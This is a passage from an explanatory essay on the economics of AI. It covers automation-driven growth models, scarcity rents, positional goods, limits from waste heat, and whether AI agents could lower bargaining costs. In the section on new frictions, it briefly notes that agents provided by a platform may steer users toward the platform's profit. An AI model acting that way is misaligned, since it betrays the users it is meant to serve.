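People can enlarge the physical sector by moving into it, and in Kording and Marinescu's model AI pushes them to do so. In their baseline simulation, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then fall. The formula for a free task leaves this movement out. Jones and Tonetti use it to ask what would happen if AI did all cognitive work, worth a third of the economy, at no cost. With $\sigma = 0.3$, output rises by just under a fifth, assuming the people who used to do that work contribute nothing afterwards. If they all took up physical work and did it as well as those already there, physical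 labour would double and output would rise by about 48%. Retraining would take years and would not suit everyone, so the actual gain would probably fall between these two figures.

### What automation did for growth after 1950

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, wanted to know how much of past growth came from automation so they could project it forward. Their paper is preliminary, and its numbers have changed from draft to draft. Version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, uses American government data for private business as a whole from 1950 to 2023 and for agriculture from 1950 to 2021. It also covers computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software from 1987 to 2017.

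In their model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms switch to the machine once it is cheaper. At the moment of the switch the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving quickly while people improve slowly. Total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of capital and labour yields, therefore grows at a rate of

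$$g = b + s_K (m - h)$$

where $m$ and $h$ are the rates at which machines and people get better at the tasks they do, $s_K$ is the share of income that goes to capital, and $b$ is the growth that would remain if machines improved no faster than people. For private business, $b$ is at most −0.1% a year, $s_K$ averages 0.35 and $m - h$ is at least 3.6 percentage points. Together these give the 1.2% a year that the official data show.

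To separate $b$ from the rest, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks, which no official statistics record. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 or more essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at various dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

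The calculation also assumes that the tasks firms automate at any given time use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks left to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as solving complex equations, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking, tend to be hard for machines. If so, the first tasks to be automated are those at which people are least productive.

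Jones and Tonetti then worked out what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950, with machines improving as fast as they really did but taking over no new tasks. At least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 disappears. Machines make the tasks they already do so cheap that the share of income going to machines, $s_K$, falls to nearly zero, and further improvement adds almost nothing to productivity. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed at least half of later productivity growth in retail trade and in software, and at least a fifth in computers.

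The 87% figure is sensitive to $\sigma$. It falls to 57% with $\sigma = 0.1$ and rises to 134% with $\sigma = 0.5$, which would mean that productivity fell. ChatGPT's estimates of how fast machines took over tasks matter even more. If the true pace was half as fast, the lower bound on $m - h$ shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method no longer guarantees that freezing automation would have slowed productivity growth much. In version 0.3, from January, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

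The broader finding, that growth came mostly from giving machines new kinds of work, is easier to believe. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that electricity, engines and the internet did not change that rate for long. He also observes that people have a hundred million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not a hundred million times more productive. One reason is that someone still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

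### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to their model. Output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output again. Jones and Tonetti consider two speeds for this loop. In one scenario, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

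| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of the economy | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person, compared with steady growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

These figures also come from version 0.4. In the January draft, the slow scenario had output 19% above the steady path by 2060. Slides that Jones presented on 1 May raise growth in the fast scenario to 13% by 2040. Even if the shape of the fast scenario is right, its dates are probably too early, because version 0.4 already has growth at 4.2% in 2020 and no such growth occurred in the early 2020s.

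The long-run outcome depends on the last few tasks. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines can take over every task, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite at a definite date, which comes before 2060 in the fast scenario. In the slow scenario, the two outcomes are indistinguishable for the first 75 years. Jones and Tonetti accept that AI could transform the economy, but argue that this can't happen until almost no tasks still need a person.

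They summarise the strength of the loop in a single number,

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5\% + 1.43x}{3\%}$$

where $x$ is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is people's own yearly improvement, 1.43 is $1/(1-\sigma)$ and 3% is the economy's initial growth rate. If $\Phi$ is above one, each round of ideas pays for a bigger next round and growth explodes. Past automation, with $x$ at 1.7%, gives a value of about 1. The computer industry, at 4%, gives about 2.

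If $\Phi$ is below one, growth settles at $\Phi/(1-\Phi)$ times the growth of the population, which is assumed to be 1% a year. The paper's more exact value of $\Phi$ for the slow scenario is 0.95, so growth would eventually reach 19% a year. If machines took over tasks only about 6% more slowly, $\Phi$ would be 0.9 and growth would level off at 9%. The long-run forecast deserves little confidence because it is so sensitive to an estimate from ChatGPT, though this sensitivity matters much less for the next few decades.

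The model's prediction of infinite income deserves no weight, because every weak link in the model is a person. Jones said on a Stanford podcast that land and natural resources could be weak links too (transcript in McDowell, 2026). Suppose they account for 5% of spending and nobody can increase their supply. With $\sigma = 0.3$, making everything else free would multiply output by at most about 3.6. That would still be a huge improvement on today's economy, so this limit counts against the strong claim far more than against the moderate one.

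### Whether AI would break the pattern

Coey (2026) replied to the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He considers its model a reasonable way to measure past automation but finds nothing in it specific to AI. In the model, a new idea improves machines at all tasks at once. In reality, he argues, companies have strong incentives to aim research at whatever is holding them back, because scarce tasks earn high pay.

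This criticism of the model's structure is fair, but it changes the forecasts less than one might expect. Companies have had the same incentive to aim research at bottlenecks since 1950, so the measured pace of automation already includes whatever that research achieved. For the criticism to change the forecasts much, AI would have to make such research more effective than it used to be. Coey suggests it could, arguing that AI may help scientists recombine earlier work and choose better experiments, which would change parameters that Jones and Tonetti hold fixed.

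He also proposes adding digital workers to the model. The output of task $i$ would then be

$$Y_i = \psi_{k} K_i + \psi_{\ell} L_i + \psi_{d} D_i$$

where $K_i$, $L_i$ and $D_i$ are the amounts of machinery, human labour and digital labour that go into the task, and each $\psi$ is the productivity of that input. People take decades to raise and train, while a company can add digital workers as fast as it can buy chips. If AI can do a task at all, the supply of workers for it stops being a constraint. A digital worker is arguably just another machine, and the original model already lets machines replace people. But a general-purpose one could take over a thousand tasks in the same year, where earlier machines took them over one at a time, and nothing in the record since 1950 resembles that.

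Coey adds that the model doesn't separately include ideas that improve AI, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up its own development. He admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them, and he doesn't estimate how much they would add to predicted growth.

In Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Peter McCluskey expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario he had seen from Jones. He believes nearly all of the difference comes from the date when robots can do general labour as well as a typical person, which he puts at around 2030. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that seem likely to need people for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at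 whichever of these jobs the economy needs to grow.

His evidence is that AI now learns in a general way, so that skill at one task carries over to others. He cites a graph from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, showing that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks, and he claims that the pattern extends to physical work. This claim is the weak point in his argument, because METR's tasks take place on computers, where an AI can easily practise millions of times, while a robot has to contend with worn joints and wet floors. He thinks robots now mainly need more data, computing power and ordinary hardware engineering, but ordinary engineering can take a long time, as power companies found with nuclear reactors.

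The elasticity $\sigma$ still matters once the weak links are no longer human, although McCluskey also argues that it doesn't. He expects limits such as energy to replace the human ones, and $\sigma$ then determines how much those limits hold back output. At his rate of 30% a year, an economy would reach the 3.6-fold ceiling in the example of land and resources in about five years. To sustain that rate, people or robots would have to keep expanding the supply of energy and materials as well as labour.

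*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the disagreement among experts than beliefs about how soon it would arrive. Two economists could therefore accept McCluskey's forecast of robots in 2030 and still expect very different growth in 2040.

### Slow benefits and quick harms

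If tasks are weak links, breaking one can lower output far more than perfecting it can raise output. Jones concludes that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. An AI that was better than everyone at software engineering would add little to output while other tasks lagged behind, yet a malicious person could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The table uses the production function to illustrate the imbalance between losses and gains for a task with 2% of spending, with $\sigma$ set at one half.

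| Amount of the task that gets done | Change in total output |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | +2% |
| Doubled | +1% |
| Halved | −2% |
| Cut by 90% | −15% |
| Cut by 99% | −66% |

Similarly, free light would save British people about 0.2% of their income, but a year without light would be a disaster.

The imbalance is worse because people have decades to reorganise around a task that gets cheaper, but only hours or days to find a substitute for one that fails. Electrification took about 50 years to transform American factories and cities, while a power cut can stop them at once.

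Jones's argument leaves out the attacker's own weak links. To turn a computer-designed virus into a weapon, someone has to obtain materials, grow the virus and keep it stable, and AI that is superb at design doesn't directly help with these steps. Nearly every step of a cyberattack happens on a computer, so the asymmetry should be strongest for cyberattacks and weaker for biological ones, at least until robots can do laboratory work. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them, though they need to protect every essential link and an attacker has to break only one.

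In his May slides, Jones estimates how much it would be worth spending to avoid such harms. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, based on what people pay to avoid small risks. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. He acknowledges that this ignores how well the spending would work, a large gap because nobody knows. He still finds it easy to justify $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American GDP. Even at that lower figure, AI would involve a trade-off between safety and other uses of the money.

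### What output leaves out

All of these models measure benefit by output, which can miss AI's most important effects. The Conversable Economist post, by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, suggests that better health might matter more to people than faster growth. At $10 million per life, a treatment that removed a 1% risk of death would be worth more to the average American than a year's income, even if it added nothing to GDP. It might reduce GDP if a cheap cure replaced years of expensive care. The eradication of smallpox would hardly show in such a model, because national accounts recorded the campaign's spending but not the value of the lives it saved.

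The models also assume a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat a tractor as a better way to do an existing task, tilling the soil, but that approach fits less well when an invention lets people do something new. They tried a version with new kinds of goods, but it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions. It is still hard to estimate what share of today's spending a new good would have had before anyone could buy it.

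GDP can also overstate benefits. If AI makes cyberattacks easier and banks spend an extra $10 billion on defence, GDP includes that spending, although customers may be no safer than before. If data centres make a town's air worse, GDP includes the computing but not the harm to residents.

Average income also does not show who receives it. In the simulations where machines take over every task, capital's share of income rises to 100%. Average income soars, but people who own no capital depend on what the owners or the government choose to give them. Jones points out that the amount available to share would be enormous and that rich countries already redistribute a lot. A society that rich could make everyone better off than today, but the growth models do not predict whether it would.

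## What stays scarce when production becomes cheap

Whether people in a very productive economy would be better off depends partly on the things machines cannot make more of, and also on how much people use of the things machines can make. Many cheap uses can add up to a large total. On Altman's figures, the electricity for one ChatGPT query costs almost nothing. Yet data centres, which do much besides AI, used about 788 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 2.4% of the world's electricity, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*.

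In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song Zichen proposes a stricter test of abundance than a low price. A good is abundant when meeting all demand for it takes a vanishing share of society's resources.

### One good that machines make and one that nobody can

People in Song's model have a stock of general resources, which they can use directly or turn into an automated good. As machines improve, each unit of resources yields more of that good, and its price falls accordingly. People also want a good in fixed supply, such as land. Nobody can make more land, so whatever people pay for it goes to its owners. Economists call this income *scarcity rent*.

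If everyone has the same taste for land relative to the direct use of resources, the total rent is

$$R = k(M - E)$$

where $M$ is the total stock of resources, $E$ is the part that people spend on the automated good, and $k$ measures how strongly they want land. Rent rises exactly when spending on the automated good falls. Suppose $M$ is 200, $k$ is 1 and people spend 100 on automated goods, so that rent is 100. Machines then become ten times as productive, and the price of automated goods falls by 90%.

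| Automated goods people now buy | Spending on them | Land rent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 20 | 180 |
| 10 times as many | 100 | 100 |
| 15 times as many | 150 | 50 |

The effect on rent depends on how quickly people tire of the automated good. If having twice as much of it cuts the value of one more unit by more than half, spending on it falls and landowners gain. If the value falls by less than half, spending rises and landowners lose. British spending on light first rose and later fell. So cheap AI won't necessarily push up the price of land, though it could well do so once people have as much of its output as they want.

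### Two households and one plot

In a simple example, one household owns a plot of 1,000 square metres and a second household, the tenant, rents part of it. Each has 100 units of resources apart from the land, spends 50 on automated goods, and divides the rest of its budget equally between land and everything else. The rent for the whole plot, including the part the owner uses, comes to 100. The tenant has 50 left, spends 25 of it on land, and gets a quarter of the plot. The owner has 50 left plus the rent of 100, spends 75 of it on land, and uses the other three quarters.

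Now automated goods become practically free, and both households take as much as they want. The tenant has 100 left and can bid 50 for land. But the owner can bid more too, so the rent doubles and the tenant still gets a quarter of the plot. This is a Pareto improvement, since both households have the same amount of land as before and more of everything else.

Automation may also change who earns what. Suppose machines replace most of the tenant's work and the plot's owner also owns the machines, leaving the tenant with 20 units of resources and the owner with 180.

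| | Before | Automated goods become free | The same, but the tenant loses most of its income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for the whole plot | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Tenant's land (square metres) | 250 | 250 | 50 |
| Tenant's spending on everything else | 25 | 50 | 10 |
| Owner's spending on everything else | 75 | 150 | 190 |

In the last column the tenant has all the automated goods it wants and is probably still worse off than before. The general rule is that a household's share of the land is

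$$(1 - \delta)\mu + \delta\epsilon$$

where $\mu$ is its share of the resources left after everyone has bought automated goods, $\epsilon$ is its share of land ownership, and $\delta$ is the fraction of the remaining budget that people spend on land. Here $\delta$ is one half, so the tenant's share is the average of 10% and zero.

Under this rule, dividing land ownership equally can let the richer household use more of the land. If the richer household has 150 units and the poorer one has 50 but owns three quarters of the plot, each uses half of the land. If they owned the plot equally, the richer household would use 62.5%. Abolishing money would not remove the scarcity either. If a government gave both households equal points to bid for land, each would get half, but a household that would rather have more medicine could not trade its points for it.

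The same reasoning applies to the chips that run AI. Song finds that a fixed stock of chips won't necessarily keep earning rent, because better software may let the chips do all the work people want. The rent persists if the chips still limit how many users the system can serve.

The paper's simulated numbers are illustrations of its theorems, not forecasts. Song assumes competition, but a monopolist could keep the price of an automated good high however little it cost to make. The model also holds the supply of the fixed good constant however high rent goes, whereas real people build upwards or move elsewhere, and it leaves out status. Song used generative AI extensively for the derivations, code and drafting, and writes that the proofs still need a final check by hand. The two formulas above are easy to verify with a few lines of algebra.

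### Goods that depend on other people not having them

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1977). Donald Hirsch, in *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*, quotes the book's definition of the positional economy, which covers things "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" and things that crowding spoils. For example, a quiet beach stops being quiet when a faster train makes it easier for everyone to reach.

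*Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (Lee, 2016) summarises the argument that every American might own a car, but they can't all have a holiday home in the Hamptons or send their children to Harvard. Harvard could admit ten times as many students, but part of what parents want is a place that most applicants fail to get, and admitting more students would make a place less exclusive.

Suppose 100 people compete for 10 senior posts, and each spends a year on an extra qualification. There are still only 10 posts, and together the applicants have spent 100 years studying. A review in The Harvard Crimson (1977) compared this kind of result to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone does. If AI could cut the year of study to a month, each applicant would save eleven months, unless they all used the time to get eleven more qualifications.

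According to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what’s left*, Hirsch argued that as people grow richer, positional goods make up a larger part of what they want, so they compete harder for them and prices rise. AI may also create new positional goods. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that proof of human involvement will become a luxury, just as people already pay extra for live theatre and handmade goods.

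Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, argued that it is a fallacy to treat growth as nothing more than rising prices for positional goods. He was right, since the value of the smallpox vaccine did not depend on other people going without it. But growth could bring many such benefits and still leave people competing for rank.

A more direct reply is that people can care about different rankings. With one ranking, 1% of people are in the top 1%. With 100 unrelated rankings, the share who are in the top 1% of at least one is

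$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Cheap travel, translation and leisure would make it easier to join a community that cares about ceramics or long-distance swimming. But this would satisfy people only to the extent that they value the rankings they do well in. For example, a champion swimmer who wanted to be the richest person in town would still be disappointed.

Some competition is also enjoyable in itself. The Economist notes that interest in chess has grown since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Players who love the game would not want the contest abolished, so the scarcity of first place hardly harms them. Bostrom distinguishes this from competition that everyone would gain by stopping, such as competition for qualifications.

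Finally, people may come to want scarce things less. The Economist recalls a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who can redesign his own passions and comes to prefer thinking about table legs, an interest for which he has few competitors. People also lose interest in status symbols without such technology. But companies that sell positional goods would have a reason to use AI to make people want them more.

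### A ceiling on energy use

Physics sets a limit of another kind. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, which is an average of about 19 terawatts. The Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight, roughly 6,400 times as much. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would match the absorbed sunlight after

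$$\frac{\ln 6400}{\ln 1.023} \approx 385 \text{ years}$$

The physicist Tom Murphy made a similar calculation in 2011 on his blog, Do the Math. He chose a growth rate of 2.3% a year because it gives a tenfold increase each century. American energy use had grown by 2.9% a year since 1650, while world energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025.

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The rate at which it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. If people release extra heat equal to a fraction $h$ of the absorbed sunlight, the average surface temperature, now about 288 kelvins (15°C), becomes

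$$T = 288 \times (1 + h)^{1/4}$$

Balbi and Lingam (2024) use this simple model in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, and the table applies it to growth of 2.3% a year.

| Years from now | Energy use (terawatts) | Warming from waste heat alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0.01°C |
| 100 | 180 | 0.1°C |
| 200 | 1,800 | 1°C |
| 300 | 17,000 | 10°C |
| 385 | 121,000 | 54°C |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6°C might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide, and that a rise of about 42°C could eventually make the planet lose much of its water. Nuclear fusion would not help, because it releases heat too. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they cannot collect more sunlight than reaches the ground.

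AI might bring the limit closer. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate that if all human energy use grew by 15% a year, the recent rate for data centres, it would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 67 years. If only data centres kept growing that fast from their 2025 level, it would take about a century, and money, chips and power stations could never run short in that time. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow the growth first.

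### Ways around the ceiling

Greater efficiency only postpones the limit. At 2.3% annual growth, doubling what we get from each unit of energy delays it by 30 years. In Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), Murphy estimated that the economy as a whole could roughly double its efficiency, though he allowed that it might triple or quadruple. Power stations and engines already convert a fair share of their heat into work, and thermodynamics limits how much more they can convert. Computing has far more room for improvement, as the gap between today's chips and Landauer's bound suggests, but cooking a meal or moving a ship does not.

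The economy can also grow faster than its energy use. Over the past 75 years, energy demand rose sixfold while the world economy grew 14-fold. Murphy doubts this can go on indefinitely. He calculates that if the economy grew by 5% a year while energy use levelled off, activities that need hardly any energy would have to make up 98% of the economy by the end of the century. Food and energy would then be absurdly cheap relative to everything else, even though both had reached their physical limits.

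He is probably right that they would not become so cheap, because richer people would bid more for a fixed supply, as they do for Song's plot. But growth doesn't require them to become that cheap. If people always spent a tenth of their income on energy, the value of what they bought with the other nine tenths could keep rising for as long as inventors found improvements that people wanted. How long that would last depends on what people want rather than on physics.

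Energy could also be used in space, where its waste heat wouldn't warm the Earth. Orbiting data centres could radiate their heat into space and send only their results to Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied to launch a constellation of them, and they treat collecting solar energy in space as the obvious next step. (Smith works for Blue Origin, which builds rockets.) Energy collected in space but used on Earth would still warm the planet. Even in space, energy use growing at Murphy's 2.3% a year would require the Sun's entire output after about 1,350 years.

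In UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits*, Murphy stresses that his extrapolation is not a prediction. He uses it to show that growth in energy use must end, and it does show that, but it is no evidence that the end is near. Waste heat from ten times today's energy use would warm the planet by about a tenth of a degree, and bringing everyone up to the average American's energy use would take only about four times today's total. Waste heat therefore rules out endless growth on Earth but would still allow everyone to become rich by present standards.

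### A small share of a huge economy

In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018) considers the physical limit and ownership together. He imagines that engineers can make superintelligence pursue its assigned goals, and that lightly regulated firms use it to grow as fast as possible. In this scenario, extreme technology reduces most resource limits to a limit on energy. With enough energy, for example, firms can recover scattered minerals or imitate a scarce natural product. Firms also become extremely efficient, but they use all the resources they save to grow further, so the damage to nature continues.

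Bostrom argued that if output became astronomical, even a tiny share would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that the argument fails if the output is mostly online services while food stays scarce and firms compete for the land and energy needed to produce it. Song's rule gives the same result, because a household that owns no land gets land in proportion to its share of purchasing power, however rich the world becomes. If that share falls a thousandfold, so does the amount of land it gets, and having a million times as many online services would not make up for hunger.

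Pueyo's own premises make hunger avoidable, though. Eight billion people each need roughly 100 watts of food energy, or 0.8 terawatts in total. If technology can turn energy into almost anything, even a process that wasted 99% of its energy could feed everyone on 80 terawatts, less than a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. People would starve only if firms pushed energy use close to the ceiling and no government reserved any for food. Pueyo assumes governments that would let this happen, and he acknowledges vast uncertainty about the whole scenario. His argument is still a good reason to guarantee people a quantity of food or land as well as a share of income, because the guaranteed quantity would not shrink as prices rose.

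### What doubling the supply would do

Imagining twice as much of a good helps show what kind of scarcity it has. Twice the usable energy would let everyone use more, so energy is scarce in quantity. AI can help most with this kind of scarcity, by finding new supplies, reducing waste or moving some uses into space.

If the plot doubled to 2,000 square metres, the tenant would welcome the extra room but would still have the same fraction of the land, and the owner would still collect the rent. That part of the tenant's problem is ownership, and to change it, somebody has to buy, give, tax or legislate. AI could help draft the law, though the owner might also use AI to oppose it.

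First place in a race is scarce by definition, and awarding two gold medals would make each worth less. A seat that people want because others can't have one is scarce in the same way. Better technology can make more races possible or lead people to care less about winning, but it can't let everyone finish first.

Many goods are scarce in all of these ways. A beach house in the Hamptons takes up part of a limited coastline, has an owner, and impresses guests because they don't have one. Faster transport could bring other beaches within reach, which would help people who only want to swim. Scarcity by definition refutes the strong claim, as the Everest climber's case did, but ownership probably matters more to most people because it can determine whether the tenant has 250 square metres or 50.

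## Whether AI agents can bargain away coordination failures

A landowner and a tenant who want the same plot can't both have all of it. In many other conflicts, both sides could gain from a deal but don't make one. These conflicts often involve an *externality*, an effect of one party's action on others that isn't included in its price.

Suppose a workshop's fumes do $500 of harm a month to the family next door, and a filter would cost the workshop $300 a month. The workshop bears none of the harm, so it has no reason to buy the filter, although the two together would be $200 a month better off with it. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that neighbors like these could settle the problem without a regulator. If the workshop has a right to pollute, the family can pay it $400 a month to use the filter, which leaves each side $100 a month better off. If the family has a right to clean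 air, the workshop buys the filter, because that is cheaper than paying the family $500 or more a month to put up with the fumes.

If the filter costs $700, the fumes continue no matter who holds the right. A workshop without a right to pollute would rather pay the family $600 than install the filter, and the family would rather have the $600 than the clean air. In Coase's argument, the initial right determines who pays but not whether the air gets cleaned, which depends on the costs.

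Now suppose that hiring a lawyer to draft the agreement and an inspector to check the filter costs $250 a month. These transaction costs exceed the $200 that the two parties would have gained from the cheaper filter, so the family goes on breathing fumes. *Information and the Coase Theorem* (Farrell, 1987) notes that some economists consider the Coase theorem a mere tautology, that people make every worthwhile deal if nothing stops them. Even so, the theorem suggests that AI might help by lowering these costs. If an AI agent could do the lawyer's and inspector's work for $5, the two parties would have $195 to share.

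### A price for each truck on the street

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that AI could cut these costs from thousands of dollars to pennies. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote it in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has an AI agent that learns their preferences and negotiates with millions of other agents.

One of his examples is a diesel truck that could drive down a residential street or take a detour. Suppose the detour costs $5 and each of 200 households would accept two cents to put up with the fumes. The truck's agent pays $4 and the truck drives through. If one household has a child with asthma and asks for $3 more, the price rises to $7 and the truck takes the detour. A ban would force the detour even in the first case, and having no rule would let the truck through even in the second. No human would negotiate over two cents, so today people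 have to choose between a blunt rule and no rule. In an emergency, such as a neighbour in labour on her way to hospital, the agents would drop the price to zero.

Krier also considers holdouts. If a developer needs every homeowner's consent, each can demand an inflated price. He proposes a "bargaining club", in which each owner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept and software turns these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Every owner gets the same price, so he thinks those who exaggerate only risk losing the deal.

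Owners have reason to report the lowest price they would accept only if their figure can't affect the price they are paid. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000, and the project is worth $150,000 to the developer. The owners' losses total $90,000, so everyone could gain. But if all three must be paid the same price, the third owner's $60,000 brings the total to $180,000, and the deal fails. If the project were worth $240,000, the third owner could ask for $80,000 instead of $60,000 and get it. Paying each owner only what they asked for would avoid the common price, but would give all three a reason to ask for more.

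Krier's other safeguard is a fee that grows with the price an owner claims. At a rate of 1% a year, an owner who claimed $10 million would owe $100,000 each year. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also charge people who really are that attached to their homes.

Krier accepts that bargaining has to start from somebody's right, either to make noise or to have quiet, and he leaves that choice to courts and democratic politics. He also accepts that wealth affects the result. A poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash now. Krier suggests that governments give poor people free agents, much as they provide public defenders. That would equalise negotiating skill but not money. If trucks had the right to use the street, a family that could spare only 50 cents might fail to keep them away, however badly the fumes affected its child. For important community decisions,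 Krier would therefore have the agents cast equal votes instead of bids.

Escrow accounts and reputation scores could enforce many small agreements, but Krier still wants courts to deal with companies that refuse to pay. He also concedes that nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen. The state has to stop such a person, and it also has to deal with the water mafia Fukuyama describes.

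### New frictions

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to make searching, negotiating and contracting much cheaper, but they are more cautious about the result. An agent's time costs little, so it could start negotiating in January 2026 over a holiday rental for the summer of 2027. It could also help people choose more suitable phone contracts. Agents could make better matching systems practical too. Economists have known since 1962 how to match two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. The method requires each person to rank all the options, which is impractical with thousands of jobs unless software can infer the ranking from a description of what the person wants.

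Making it easier to act also causes congestion. Suppose 100 people each apply for 10 of 100 jobs, so each job gets about 10 applications. If AI writes the letters and everyone applies for every job, each job gets 100 applications, though the number of jobs is the same. Each applicant gains by sending more applications when others don't, but when everyone does, employers spend more time screening and may choose less well.

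Sellers can respond to clever shoppers by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences for the same product, but it largely didn't. Fake identities are another problem. On Krier's street, one person might invent 50 residents with asthma and collect 50 fees. Preventing that requires a reliable way to prove that each agent represents a different real person, which costs money and may reduce privacy.

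AI agents may also fail to act in their users' interests. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring to a platform from agents that the platform provides, which may steer customers towards whatever profits the platform. (One of the paper's five authors works for Amazon.) They conclude that the net effect of AI agents on welfare is an empirical question.

### What each side keeps secret

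Even if agents cost nothing, never made mistakes and served their owners loyally, some good deals would still fail because each side knows something the other doesn't. The workshop's owner knows what the filter costs, the family knows how much the fumes bother them, and both have reasons to exaggerate.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied this problem for one buyer and one seller of a single object. Each knows what the object is worth to them and treats the other's value as an independent random draw from a known range. Either can refuse to take part, and no outsider subsidises them. If the two ranges overlap and every value within them is possible, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

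In the standard example, the buyer's value $v$ and the seller's cost $c$ are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be

$$\int_0^1 \int_0^v (v-c)\,dc\,dv = \int_0^1 \frac{v^2}{2}\,dv = \frac{1}{6}$$

The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* shows why the gains from trade are too small to keep both sides honest. If trade is fully efficient, a buyer who reports $v$ gets the object with probability $v$. A buyer whose true value is slightly higher, $v + \Delta$, could also report $v$ and earn $v\Delta$ more than a buyer whose value is $v$. To keep buyers honest, the procedure must therefore let their profit rise at the rate $v$. A buyer with value $v$ then earns $v^2/2$, which averages $1/6$ across buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller must also earn $1/6$ on average. Together they must earn $1/3$, twice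 what the trades produce.

An outsider could pay the missing $1/6$, but the money would have to come from taxpayers. The subsidy would raise the gains from trade by only about $0.026$ over the best unsubsidised procedure, so if collecting the tax wasted more than about 16 cents per dollar, the waste would exceed the gain.

Without a subsidy, the best the two can do is name prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. When each side responds as well as possible to the other, a seller with cost $c$ asks for $\tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}$ and a buyer with value $v$ offers $\tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}$. On a scale from $0 to $100, a seller with a cost of $40 asks for $51.67 and a buyer with a value of $60 offers $48.33, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $20. If the seller's cost were $30, she would ask for $45 and they would trade.

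In general they trade only if $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least $1/4$. If $g$ is the gap between the two, the average gain is

$$\int_{1/4}^{1} g(1-g)\,dg = \frac{9}{64}, \qquad \frac{9/64}{1/6} = \frac{27}{32} \approx 84\%$$

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better in this example. This procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the possible gains, because the missed deals are the least valuable.

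### Why faster negotiation does not help

The proof covers every form of bargaining. Suppose two sides negotiate over any number of rounds and have settled on their best strategies. Each side could instead report its figure to a machine that plays its strategy for it. Neither would gain by lying, because a lie would only make the machine play in a way that side could have played itself. A single round of honest reports can therefore reach any result that a long negotiation can, and the theorem shows that no such round can be fully efficient.

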